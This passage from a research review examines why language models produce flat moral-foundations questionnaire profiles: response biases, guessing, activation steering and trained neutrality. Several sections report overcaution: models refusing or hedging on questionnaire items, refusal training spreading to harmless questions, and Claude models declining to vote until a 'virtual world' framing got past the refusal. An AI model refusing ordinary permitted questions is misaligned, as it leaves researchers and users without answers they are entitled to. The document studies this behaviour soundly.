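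Most newer results suggest that models are not conservative. Kirgis found a liberal slant in how models rated the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Costa and colleagues tested 15 models on the MFQ-30, and 12 of them are closer to the human liberals than to the conservatives on the distance measure that Abdulhai and colleagues used. The exceptions are GPT-4o Mini, whose profile has a liberal shape, and the two models with the flattest profiles, GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

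A liberal-looking profile is harder to produce by accident than a flat one. A model that repeats the same digit for every item can't score care and fairness two points above purity, so a gap that large shows that its ratings depend on the items. The gap doesn't establish that the model takes a liberal position on taxes or immigration. A model trained to avoid harmful or discriminatory answers might rate care and fairness highly without having any general political outlook.

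These findings are evidence against the idea that language models as a class are conservative. They provide little evidence about the minority with flat profiles, because the liberal slant comes mostly from models with uneven profiles.

### Evenness as a moral ideal

A flat profile could also reflect a considered moral view. Haidt has long argued that concern for loyalty, authority and purity belongs in morality alongside concern for harm and fairness. He writes on his website that American liberals try to build a morality from care and fairness alone, while conservatives, especially religious ones, use all five foundations. In *When Morality Opposes Justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) argue that conservatives have many moral concerns that liberals don't recognize as moral at all.

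Graham and colleagues describe moral systems as ways of restraining selfishness so that people can live together. The individualizing foundations do this by protecting individuals, and the binding foundations do it by strengthening groups. If both ways work, someone who dismisses loyalty or authority is ignoring something that helps societies function. A respondent who gives all five foundations substantial weight might then have a broader moral view than one who cares only about harm and fairness.

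There is some evidence that moral breadth is connected with understanding other people. Graham and colleagues considered whether people who feel little moral force in loyalty, authority and purity would misjudge those who do. When participants answered the questionnaire as a typical liberal and a typical conservative, everyone exaggerated the differences, but liberals were the least accurate about both groups. Such understanding would be useful for a model that answers people with very different values. However, a model could predict conservatives' answers well without giving loyalty or purity as much weight as they do.

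Critics object that the binding foundations also cause harm. PsyPost (2010), summarizing the original research, notes that equal concern for all five foundations doesn't make conservatives more moral, since authority can support sensible discipline or blind obedience. Smith and colleagues (2014) note that harm often accompanies strong commitments to obedience, loyalty and purity, and ask whether people can get the social benefits of these commitments without becoming willing to harm or devalue outsiders. If not, giving the binding foundations as much weight as care would be a moral mistake.

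Another objection, from a critic whose text appears on the website for Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind*, is that many of the questions are ambiguous enough for liberals and conservatives to give the same answer. One authority item, for example, is about whether an action caused chaos or disorder. Someone might find this very relevant because disorder gets people hurt, which is a concern about care. Equal scores on care and authority could then come from a single concern counted twice.

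The theory doesn't settle whether an even profile is good. *Moral Foundations Theory* describes the project as "descriptive, not normative". It aims to explain which moral concerns people have, and the fact that people have a concern doesn't establish how much weight it deserves.

Even if Haidt is right about moral breadth, breadth doesn't require a flat profile. Someone can take all five foundations seriously, giving each one real weight, and still care most about cruelty. A respondent who answers 2 throughout has an even profile but gives every foundation less weight than the average American moderate does. The lowest of the five scores is therefore a better indication of breadth than the range of the scores.

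Equal scores also don't indicate which foundation a respondent would put first when two conflict. The MFQ-30 includes one statement that justice is the most important requirement for a society and another that people should stay loyal to relatives who have done wrong. A respondent can agree strongly with both and score high on fairness and loyalty, but those scores don't show whether that person would report a brother who committed a crime.

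## Flat profiles from answers that ignore the question

A model can get a flat profile without weighing any moral concern if its ratings depend little or not at all on the content of the items. Several response biases can cause this, and they produce different patterns in the ratings.

### Four habits that flatten a profile

In the crudest case, a model gives every item the same number, which makes its profile exactly flat. Andersen and Dichas found that NorMistral 7B, a model built for Norwegian, almost always answered 1 until they ended the prompt with "Svar:" (Norwegian for "Answer:"). Of the digits on the scale, 1 comes first in the model's numbered vocabulary, so the choice probably had nothing to do with morality. Meyer and colleagues found five models that gave one digit throughout a personality questionnaire. These models ranged from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable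 numbers that make up a model), so the problem isn't confined to the very smallest models.

A model may instead prefer a position, such as the last option in the list, regardless of its label. If the layout stays the same, this looks like a default digit. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first, according to Kreutner and colleagues. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of models that imitate demographic groups, reports that reversing the options shifted average answers by about a fifth of the scale, again in favor of later options. On the MFQ-30, a shift of that size would be one point per item, or 6 points on a foundation's total.

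Uncertainty can also produce middle answers. A model that can't tell which rating fits may spread its probability over the whole scale or choose a middle rating, and either way its average moves toward the center. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models similarly avoided extreme scores when grading other texts. Uncertainty is different from evasion, where the model would otherwise give a definite rating.

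Acquiescence raises the scores for every foundation on the MFQ-30, but it doesn't necessarily flatten the profile. The gaps between foundations shrink only if ratings reach the top of the scale or if the model agrees by default instead of rating each item.

### How far guessing shrinks the gaps

Suppose a model would rate an item r if it relied only on the content, but it spreads a share k of its probability evenly over the digits 1 to 6. Those six digits average 3.5, so:

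expected rating = (1 − k) × r + k × 3.5

Adding up six items gives the total for a foundation:

expected total = (1 − k) × informed total + k × 21

The last term is the same for every foundation, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and every gap shrinks to (1 − k) times its original size. The table applies this to the average Norwegian profile, where fairness is 7 points above purity.

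| Share of guessing (k) | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Fairness minus purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 21.3 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 20.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0 |

At k = 0.8, the gap is less than a quarter of a point per item, and most readers would call the profile flat. The foundations stay in the same order, though, so a nearly flat profile can still weakly reflect the informed one.

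The formula also works when a model gives a default digit, if that digit replaces 3.5. The gaps between foundation scores shrink by the same factor, but the scores move toward the default digit instead of the center of the scale.

The effect depends on how researchers turn probabilities into ratings. If an item's content points to a single digit and k = 0.8 is spread evenly, that digit has a probability of 0.33 and each of the others has 0.13. A majority vote over many samples, or a single answer at temperature 0, would still return the informed digit and show the full 7-point gap. Only means and first-token scoring would show a smaller gap. With a default digit instead, majority vote returns the default for every item once it has more than half the probability. The profile then becomes perfectly flat, while a mean still shows a reduced gap.

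### Six models on a Norwegian questionnaire

Andersen and Dichas ran the most direct test of this explanation on a moral questionnaire. They gave the Norwegian MFQ-30 to six open-weight models. At first they asked for a digit and extracted it with a program, but the NorMistral models wrote Norwegian sentences and Qwen2.5 1.5B mostly repeated one number. They then switched to first-token scoring, with each item in a new conversation.

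They also calculated each model's probability of passing both attention checks, which require an answer in the correct half of the scale. To count as engaged, a model had to match the Norwegian respondents' pass rate of 92.2%.

The table shows the results for the usual scale and for a reversed scale, where 1 meant the strongest endorsement. The last column shows how much the foundation totals moved when the persona prompt changed from someone devoted to care and fairness to someone devoted to loyalty, authority and tradition. It adds the rise in the binding average to the fall in the individualizing average, so the maximum is 60.

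| Model | Usual scale | Reversed scale | Movement between personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Passed | Passed | 32.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | Passed | Passed | 21.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Passed (99%) | Failed (about 30%) | 20.0 |
| NorMistral 11B | Failed | Failed | About 11.5 |
| NorMistral 7B | Failed | Failed | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Failed | Failed | 0.4 |

The exact cutoff hardly matters, because no model had a pass probability between 37.2% and 93.8% in any condition with one item per prompt.

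Andersen and Dichas report that the three failing models scored near the human average on every foundation. Someone who looked only at the scores could have taken them for the most human-like of the six. The passing models were further from the human average. Gemma 4 differed because of its high care and fairness scores, and Qwen3 14B differed partly because it scored 26.7 on purity, compared with 20.0 for people.

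The pass rates also put a rough limit on guessing. If a model picks evenly across the whole scale with probability k and otherwise answers in the correct half, it gets each control item right with probability 1 − k/2, and both with probability (1 − k/2)². At k = 0.8 this is 36%, close to the best result for a failing model. At a pass rate of 92.2%, k can be at most about 0.08, which would shrink the gaps in a profile by 8%. This limit applies to the moral items only if the model guesses on them as often as on the control items. It may well guess more on the moral items, since it is easy to decide whether skill at math is morally relevant.

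A model that ignores the items completely puts the same share q of its probability in the upper half of the scale on both items. Its chance of passing is then q × (1 − q), which is at most 25%. With a persona prompt describing an ordinary Norwegian respondent, and averaging over both scale orders, NorMistral 7B passed 17.1% of the time, NorMistral 11B 19.3% and Qwen2.5 1.5B 33.1%. Because 33.1% is above the limit, even Qwen2.5 must have given somewhat different answers to the two items.

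Other evidence also points to a faint signal in the failing models. Andersen and Dichas tried four versions of the cue at the end of the prompt and compared the resulting orders of the foundations. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the orders agreed at 0.96 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.76 for NorMistral 7B, more than chance would explain. Partial guessing would produce this result, since it shrinks the gaps between foundations but keeps the foundations in the same order. The agreement doesn't show that the models have moral priorities, because a consistent reaction to particular words would have the same effect.

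A model that fails an attention check may have misunderstood the item rather than ignored it. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) describes older models whose scores for "It is better to do good than to do bad" ranged from fairly negative to slightly positive. The paper attributes this to the models relying too much on single words, and the sentence contains "bad".

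### What reversing the scale revealed

Qwen3 8B passed the attention checks 99% of the time with the usual scale but only about 30% of the time with the reversed one. Andersen and Dichas conclude that it relied more on the position of the digits than on the meaning of their labels. It can't have ignored the labels entirely, or it would have failed almost every time. A model would pass 30% of the time if it put just over half its probability on the correct half of the scale for each item.

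Averaging can produce a flat profile when a model ignores a reversed answer scale. Suppose a model rates fairness items high and purity items low, but treats 6 as the strongest endorsement even when the scale is reversed. If a foundation's total is T on the usual scale, its recoded total on the reversed scale is 42 − T. The two totals average 21 for every foundation, although the model distinguished between the foundations in both runs. Andersen and Dichas therefore averaged the two orders only for models that passed in both orders.

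The persona prompt for an ordinary Norwegian respondent raised Qwen3 8B's pass rate on the reversed scale to about 98%. It described someone honest and attentive who had grown up in a Nordic welfare state and had a moderate moral outlook, but it didn't explain how to read the scale. The model could evidently use the reversed labels, but without a persona it mostly didn't. A failed check therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and the same model may pass with a different one. The three models that failed with the usual scale still failed with the persona.

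### Flattening a profile from the inside

Andersen and Dichas also tried to change the models' answers by altering their activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They ran a model on a sentence about deep loyalty to family, group and country, and on another about betraying them without hesitation. They averaged the activations at the model's fifteenth layer for each sentence and subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector. They then added five times this vector at the same layer while the model answered the questionnaire, hoping to raise its loyalty score.

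Both Qwen3 models lost nearly all differences between the foundations. Their five totals were within 0.13 points of one another, and within 0.04 when the researchers subtracted the vector to push the models toward betrayal. NorMistral 7B's answers became more uniform as the steering got stronger. With a vector for the binding foundations, it gave four different ratings across the items at strength 5, two at strength 15 and only one at strength 20.

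Qwen3 14B had passed the attention checks both ways before this intervention. An intervention can therefore flatten an uneven profile without making the model's morality more balanced. Ordinary flat profiles may have a different internal cause. The researchers used one pair of sentences per vector and the same layer in every model. Gemma 4 kept more of its differences between foundations.

The study is also limited to models with at most 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. It ran each condition only once. Repeating the same prompt would not have changed the results, because the probabilities are fixed, but rewording the instructions might have changed them a lot.

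It is also unclear how the failing models answered. According to an appendix, both NorMistral models wrote prose instead of digits, but first-token scoring uses the probabilities of the digits regardless of what the model would have written. The appendix also says Qwen2.5 1.5B settled on the midpoint of the scale, "typically '5'". The midpoint of a 1-to-6 scale is 3.5, and answering 5 throughout would give a purity total 10 points above the human average.

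### Why answering 4 to everything looks human

Andersen and Dichas measured how far a profile is from the average Norwegian with the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of a model's five totals, μ is the list of human averages, and Σ is the human covariance matrix, which records how much people vary on each foundation and how the foundations vary together. A difference from the human average counts for less if it is on a foundation where people vary a lot, or if it follows a human pattern, such as scoring high on both care and fairness.

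Take a respondent who answers 4 to every item. Each total is 24, and the table compares this with the Norwegian averages.

| Foundation | Difference from the human average | In standard deviations | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −2.7 | −0.64 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | −3.0 | −0.79 | 0.62 |
| Loyalty | +2.4 | +0.52 | 0.27 |
| Authority | +2.0 | +0.44 | 0.20 |
| Purity | +4.0 | +0.80 | 0.64 |

Every total is within one standard deviation of the human average. If the foundations were uncorrelated, d² would be the sum of the last column, 2.15. With the published correlations, it is 2.04.

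d² is 3.65 for Gemma 4 and 6.26 for Qwen3 14B, the two models that passed under both scale orders. A respondent who gives the same answer to every question without reading it can therefore be closer to the average Norwegian than either model. The other constant answers give very different results.

| Answer to every item | d² from the average Norwegian |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.3 |
| 2 | 21.3 |
| 3 | 7.6 |
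| 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 15.7 |
| Even guessing (3.5 on average) | 3.8 |

All of these profiles are perfectly flat, so the distance depends only on their level. It is smallest near 4 because the average Norwegian rating is about 3.9. The same respondent, answering 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, was also very close to American conservatives.

Real people are usually further from the average. The average d² across the people in a sample equals the number of scores, which is 5 here. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, only about 16% of Norwegians are closer to the Norwegian average than someone who answers 4 to every question. A small distance shows that a profile is close to the population average, which hardly anyone matches exactly.

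The Norwegian persona reduced d² to 2.05 for Gemma 4, 2.37 for Qwen3 14B and 1.81 for Qwen3 8B, which is about the distance for a respondent who answers 4 to every question. The models passed the attention checks with this persona, so their answers had a better basis than that respondent's, but the distance alone doesn't show the difference. Steering Gemma 4 toward betrayal brought it even closer to Norwegians, from 5.42 to 1.87 on the usual scale, and narrowed the gap between its highest and lowest totals from 12.6 points to 4.7.

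*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) shows the same problem on a larger scale, in 43 models given questions from an American census survey. The models favored whichever answer was labeled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options to remove this bias, the answers of models without instruction training became nearly uniform, as if they were guessing. Models then seemed to best represent whichever groups of people had answers closest to uniform. Those models are old, but the same statistical problem applies to new ones.

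### Acquiescence and position bias in newer models

Direct tests don't support the idea that language models generally agree with everything. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* compares five models' answers to different versions of the same questions, mostly about legal texts. In English, turning a choice between two labels into a yes/no question increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. When the models were asked whether they disagreed, "no" meant agreement, but four of the five still chose it more often than they had chosen the second label, so they seemed to prefer the word itself. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

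Other tests also find that models differ in whether they lean toward agreeing or disagreeing. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine older models, and its measure of acquiescence was slightly positive for Llama 2 7B and clearly negative for Llama 2 13B. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favor "yes" and others strongly favor "no".

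Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, measured acquiescence on rating scales. They had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees and compared the models' answers with the employees' own. Two of the questionnaires include reverse-keyed items. On average, the models agreed slightly more than the employees did, by 0.24 of a human standard deviation. The shift was positive for 29 models and ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

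A bigger difference was that the models chose the midpoint of the scale more often than people did and the ends less often. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers across items averaged 0.79 for models and 1.19 for people. If the smaller spread came entirely from pulling all ratings toward one point, the gaps between foundations would shrink by about a third. That would make a profile flatter but not flat, and the result may not carry over from questions about work to questions about morality.

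Meyer and colleagues found much stronger bias in their 56 models, none of which had a persona. They compared each model's average rating on ordinary items with its average on reverse-keyed ones. Among people the two averages correlate at about −0.7 to −0.8, because someone who agrees that they worry a lot will disagree that they stay calm. Among models, the correlation was between +0.61 and +0.81. If ρ is this correlation, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is:

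share from bias = (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

This gives 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people. Some models leaned toward high ratings and others toward low ones, so a general tendency to agree can't be the cause. On average, the ten commercial models had about half as much bias as the open ones, but still more than the average person. Size made little difference to bias among the open models.

These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any one answer is bias. If training has given most models similar personalities, even a modest bias could account for most of the remaining differences between them. Meyer and colleagues also tested personality and attitudes to risk, and caution that their results may not extend to other areas. But on questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items, like the MFQ-30, the models' answers had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally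 suggest a well-measured trait. On questionnaires with equal numbers of regular and reverse-keyed items, the consistency disappeared.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instead found that ordinary and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as they should, in all 31 models they checked. The two results are compatible because Meyer and colleagues compared different models without personas, while Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared different personas within each model. A persona gives the model a definite basis for its answers, which may also be why Qwen3 8B began to use the reversed labels.

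In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 configurations, whether they approved of or opposed actions in 20 moral dilemmas. He varied the order and labels of the answers to separate preferences for a particular word, for a particular position, and for saying yes to whatever the question proposes. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias.

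On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna at its lowest reasoning setting had almost no preference for either "yes" or "no", but it had a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, whatever the labels were. Bias toward the affirmative verdict is the closest of Huang's measures to acquiescence. Reasoning reduced some of these biases but didn't remove them all.

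The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model had almost no preference between the options and almost disappeared where its preference was clear. On a moral questionnaire, they would then mainly pull ratings toward the default for concerns on which the model has no strong preference. Huang also collected numerical ratings with different scales and wordings, and these were much more consistent than the yes/no answers. Leading models are therefore less likely to ignore the content of a rating question than their yes/no answers might suggest.

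Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences in their scores. Models differed mainly in how readily they endorsed statements about inner experience and how much they favored socially desirable answers. These habits affected many questionnaires, but the answers still depended on what the items said, though not always on the trait the questionnaire was supposed to measure.

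### What this explanation predicts

If a flat profile comes from ignoring the items, the model should fail tests that a respondent with evenly weighted moral concerns would pass.

| Change to the questionnaire | Model that repeats a default digit | Model that weighs the foundations evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Add morally irrelevant items | Same rating as for moral items | Much lower ratings |
| Reverse the scale and recode | A total of T becomes 42 − T | Totals stay about the same |
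| Add reverse-keyed items | Same digit as for ordinary items | Opposite end of the scale if its view is strong |
| Add a persona with strong moral views | Little change | Scores move toward the persona |

Reversing the scale doesn't catch a model that guesses evenly, because its totals are 21 either way. The attention checks usually catch it, and they are more reliable if the researcher calculates the probability of passing. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for only half the items. This could separate bias from content without new reverse-keyed statements, but they haven't tested it.

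If this explanation is right, flat profiles should also be more common where models understand the questions less well, such as in small models or less familiar languages. GPT-4o-mini's MFQ-2 profile in Aksoy's study is a possible case, since its range was 2.11 in English and only 0.46 in Arabic. Shrinkage alone would require k to be about 0.78. If the model had guessed evenly across the five-point scale, that would have lowered its care score from 4.90 to 3.4, but the Arabic score was 3.92. The default answers would have to average about 3.65, so the model would need to favor the digit 4. Attention checks in both languages would show whether it does.

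## Flat profiles from evasion and trained neutrality

A language model can pass every attention check on a moral questionnaire and still answer evasively, by refusing, hedging or picking a middle rating on items where it would otherwise give a definite one. Some of the largest AI companies train their models to stay neutral on contested questions, which may cause some of the middle ratings.

### Where the middle ratings fall

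A model that ignores the items may give middle ratings everywhere, even to an item about being good at math. An evasive model should give middle ratings only where a definite answer would mean taking sides. The MFQ-30 has contested statements in several foundations. One fairness item is about rich children inheriting a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing, and one authority item is about men and women having different roles in society. The table gives invented ratings for four respondents.

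| Item | Definite | Evasive | Moderate | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion for people who suffer (care) | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Unequal inheritance is wrong (fairness, contested) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Children need to learn respect for authority (authority) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Men and women have different roles (authority, contested) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Being good at math (attention check) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

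The definite and evasive respondents differ only on the two contested items. This difference barely shows in the foundation scores, because each score averages contested and uncontested items. If a model would strongly reject the statement about gender roles but answers 2 or 3 instead, its authority score rises by only 0.33 to 0.5.

Middle ratings that cluster on contested items are good evidence that the model's answers depend on the content of the questions. They are weaker evidence of evasion, because a thoughtful respondent is also most likely to be undecided on those items.

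### When neutrality flattens a profile

If a model gives neutral answers on every foundation, its profile is flat. If it does so only on loyalty, authority and purity, the effect on its profile depends on what its definite ratings would have been. For example, one hypothetical model might otherwise rate these three foundations fairly high, and another might rate them low. If both answer neutrally by alternating between 2 and 3, they both average 2.5, which lowers the first model's scores and raises the second's.

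| Foundation | First model, definite | Second model, definite | Either model, neutral on everything | Either model, neutral on binding foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Fairness | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Loyalty | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Authority | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Purity | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Range | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 2.0 |

When the models are neutral only on the binding foundations, the first model's profile becomes steeper and the second's becomes flatter. The two profiles also become identical, although the models' definite ratings for authority were 2.5 points apart.

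Real models' scores closely resemble those in the last column. Across the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested, the average scores are 4.1 for care, 4.4 for fairness, 2.5 for loyalty, 2.5 for authority and 1.9 for purity. But American moderates also score close to the middle on loyalty and authority, and a middling average can come from strong ratings in both directions. Some models clearly weren't neutral on the binding foundations. GPT-4.1, for example, averaged 1.42 on loyalty and 0.98 on purity, which is impossible with middle ratings alone.

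Evasion can also produce a profile that is flat at the bottom of the scale rather than the middle. On the MFQ-2, respondents rate how well a statement describes them, and even the middle option endorses the statement to some degree. A model trained to disclaim personal opinions could therefore reasonably answer "Does not describe me at all" to everything. This might contribute to MistralNeMo's flat Arabic profile in Aksoy's study, where the level was only 2.03, but the foundation scores aren't enough to confirm it.

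### How training could teach neutrality

In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. A one-sided answer about abortion will put off some of the people judging it, so a balanced one may win more often even if nobody intended to train neutrality. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the model may also start declining harmless questions on similar topics, such as whether killing can ever be right.

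Developers also write explicit rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI wants the model to describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". Fundamental human rights violations are an exception, so a model asked whether slavery should be legal should clearly answer that it is wrong. OpenAI also rejects "false neutrality" on questions with no real moral ambiguity, and it counts refusing to discuss a controversial topic as pushing an agenda.

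That version dates from October 2025, and OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the neutrality rules, but both updates included small edits that the notes don't describe.

A model that applied these rules to the MFQ-30 would probably not have a flat profile. Cruelty and the denial of rights are close to the human rights exception, so it would take a clear position on those items. It would stay neutral on chastity and gender roles, which are contested. It would therefore probably score high on care and fairness and near the middle on the binding foundations, as in the last column of the table. Its profile would be flat only if it applied the neutrality rule far more widely than OpenAI intends.

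In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and OpenAI accepts the reply that the model is flipping an imaginary coin and landing on yes. If a model answered a questionnaire this way, flipping between 0 and 5 for each of a foundation's six items, its score from one run would typically be about a point away from 2.5, but its average over 100 runs would be close to 2.5 on every foundation. A strict prompt could therefore turn evasion into answers that look like guessing.

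Anthropic trains its Claude models toward similar behavior. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding a model for responses that fit written character traits. One trait is that Claude discusses topics such as abortion and gun control "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". Another is that nobody should be able to identify it as conservative or liberal from its answers. Anthropic has used traits like these since early 2024 and calls the process experimental.

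A profile that is neither conservative nor liberal needn't be flat. The midpoint between the average American liberal and conservative on the MFQ-30 is 3.5 for care, 3.4 for fairness, 2.4 for loyalty, 2.8 for authority and 2.5 for purity, a range of 1.1.

Anthropic also wants Claude, in conversations about social change, to respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". A model that learned this might rate loyalty and authority higher than it otherwise would, which could flatten its profile without any evasion. If it also gave those foundations more weight in its other judgments, its profile would be balanced, even though the balance came from training.

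Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the company's main description of the values it wants Claude to have. Under it, Claude should give balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, but operators (businesses that build products on Claude) can turn this off. Another passage, quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, compares Claude to professionals who deal with the public and generally keep their political opinions to themselves.

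Anthropic doesn't want neutrality to become a general habit of hedging. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and warn that training on quite narrow behavior often has broad effects. For example, if Claude learned to always recommend professional help on emotional topics, it might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. By the same logic, though they don't report this, training a model not to take sides on abortion might affect how it answers a question about loyalty to one's family.

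How much neutrality a study finds may also depend on how the researchers access the model. On its own platforms, Anthropic gives Claude instructions about even-handedness in the system prompt, the text a model receives before each conversation. Researchers who use the programming interface don't get these instructions unless they add them. The same model may therefore give more definite ratings in a questionnaire study than in Anthropic's app.

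Written rules are an imperfect guide to what models do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering all the text-based parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied with 72% and GPT-5.4 Thinking with 87%, but these figures cover all the rules together. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with prompts based on the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that OpenAI's models were relatively good at presenting varied political opinions. GPT-4.1, one of those OpenAI models, has the second-widest range (3.57) of the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested.

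### Refusals and middle answers in practice

Early questionnaire studies often had trouble getting answers. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) could analyze only GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 because they got no valid results from Gemini Pro or Llama 2. A result may be invalid because the model refused to answer or because it failed to follow the format. In nearly all the invalid replies that Röttger and colleagues (2024) read, the model evaded the question by disclaiming any opinion, often while discussing the proposition.

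Smith-Vaniz and colleagues saw both refusals and middle answers while developing their prompt. Claude at first refused or added unrequested justifications, and complied only after they revised the wording. ChatGPT was more compliant but kept giving middle answers to controversial items, such as those on gender roles, across different versions of the prompt. Evasion would produce this pattern. However, they don't report how often it happened, and their four models averaged about 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 5, so middle ratings can't have been the norm.

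The study also included an uncensored version of Vicuna to see how weaker safety training might affect the answers. This comparison could have been informative about evasion, but the statistics weren't strong enough to draw conclusions about differences between individual models.

Newer models still vary a lot in how often they choose a neutral option. Kwakernaak (2026), in *Moral Priming*, had four models fill in a Dutch voting-advice questionnaire on behalf of 160 invented voters. The models could answer each of the questionnaire's 30 political statements only with "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". Together, the voters' descriptions conveyed every combination of the five moral foundations, including none, without naming the foundations.

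| Model | Neutral answers out of 4,800 | Share | Variance between versions of a voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,659 | 35% | 0.118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,026 | 21% | 0.170 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 659 | 14% | 0.195 |
| Grok 4 | 497 | 10% | 0.251 |

The last column measures how much a model's answers changed when Kwakernaak reworded a voter's description without changing the voter's moral concerns. Claude's answers were the most stable, and Kwakernaak suggests that its caution may be part of the reason. This is likely because of the scoring, which counts "disagree" as −1, "neutral" as 0 and "agree" as 1. Switching between "neutral" and "agree" adds a quarter as much variance as switching equally often between "disagree" and "agree", so frequent neutral answers can make a model look more consistent than it would if it gave definite answers.

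A neutral answer wasn't always evasive, because the models were answering for someone else, and a voter who cares about order and tradition may have no obvious view on a particular policy. Grok, which took a position most often, answered "neutral" to all 30 statements for two of the five voters whose descriptions contained no moral concerns. That was sensible, because those descriptions gave it no basis for taking a position. Claude gave the most neutral answers overall but never answered "neutral" to all 30 statements for any voter. A model's total number of neutral answers is therefore a poor measure of its evasiveness.

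### What happens when a model has to choose

Kwakernaak also describes an earlier study of the 2024 American presidential election, in which researchers asked models to vote for Biden or Trump. Some models, including every Claude model in the study, declined more than half the time. When the researchers added that the election was taking place "in a virtual world", the refusals stopped, and the models overwhelmingly voted for Biden.

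That is close to the definition of evasion, since the models gave a definite answer once the setting changed. If they had been undecided, their forced votes should have been more evenly split. But Kwakernaak questions whether a forced vote is valid evidence of political bias, because it leaves out the model's ordinary impartial behavior. The objection matters most to someone who wants to know what users will encounter, since a voter who asks such a model for advice may get a refusal, which the forced vote wouldn't predict. The forced vote is still useful for interpreting a flat profile, because it shows that neutral behavior can hide a consistent lean.

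Language may also affect how often models stay neutral. Kwakernaak cites a study in which models gave more neutral answers to a German voting-advice questionnaire when it was translated into English, possibly because they learn mostly from English text. If neutrality training works best in English, evasion should flatten English profiles the most. But in Aksoy's data, flat profiles were more common in other languages, which fits poor understanding or translation problems better than evasion.

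### Even-handed help and flat profiles

Anthropic's test of political bias uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair request the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives. A grading model checks whether the two responses are similarly helpful, thorough and well supported, and also records refusals. Anthropic ran the test on six models in 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader.

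| Model | Even-handedness | Range on the MFQ-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 3.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 1.00 (doubtful) |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2.15 |

The ranges come from the study by Costa and colleagues, which covered only three of these models. That is too few to reveal a general relationship, but Grok 4 shows that a model can be almost perfectly even-handed and still have a very uneven moral profile. The two measures are about different things, so a model can write equally good essays for and against a law on sexual morality while rating chastity as unimportant.

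Refusals were rare in this test, ranging from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. But most of the requests were for arguments, stories and analysis, and a model that will write an essay for either side may still refuse to rate its own views.

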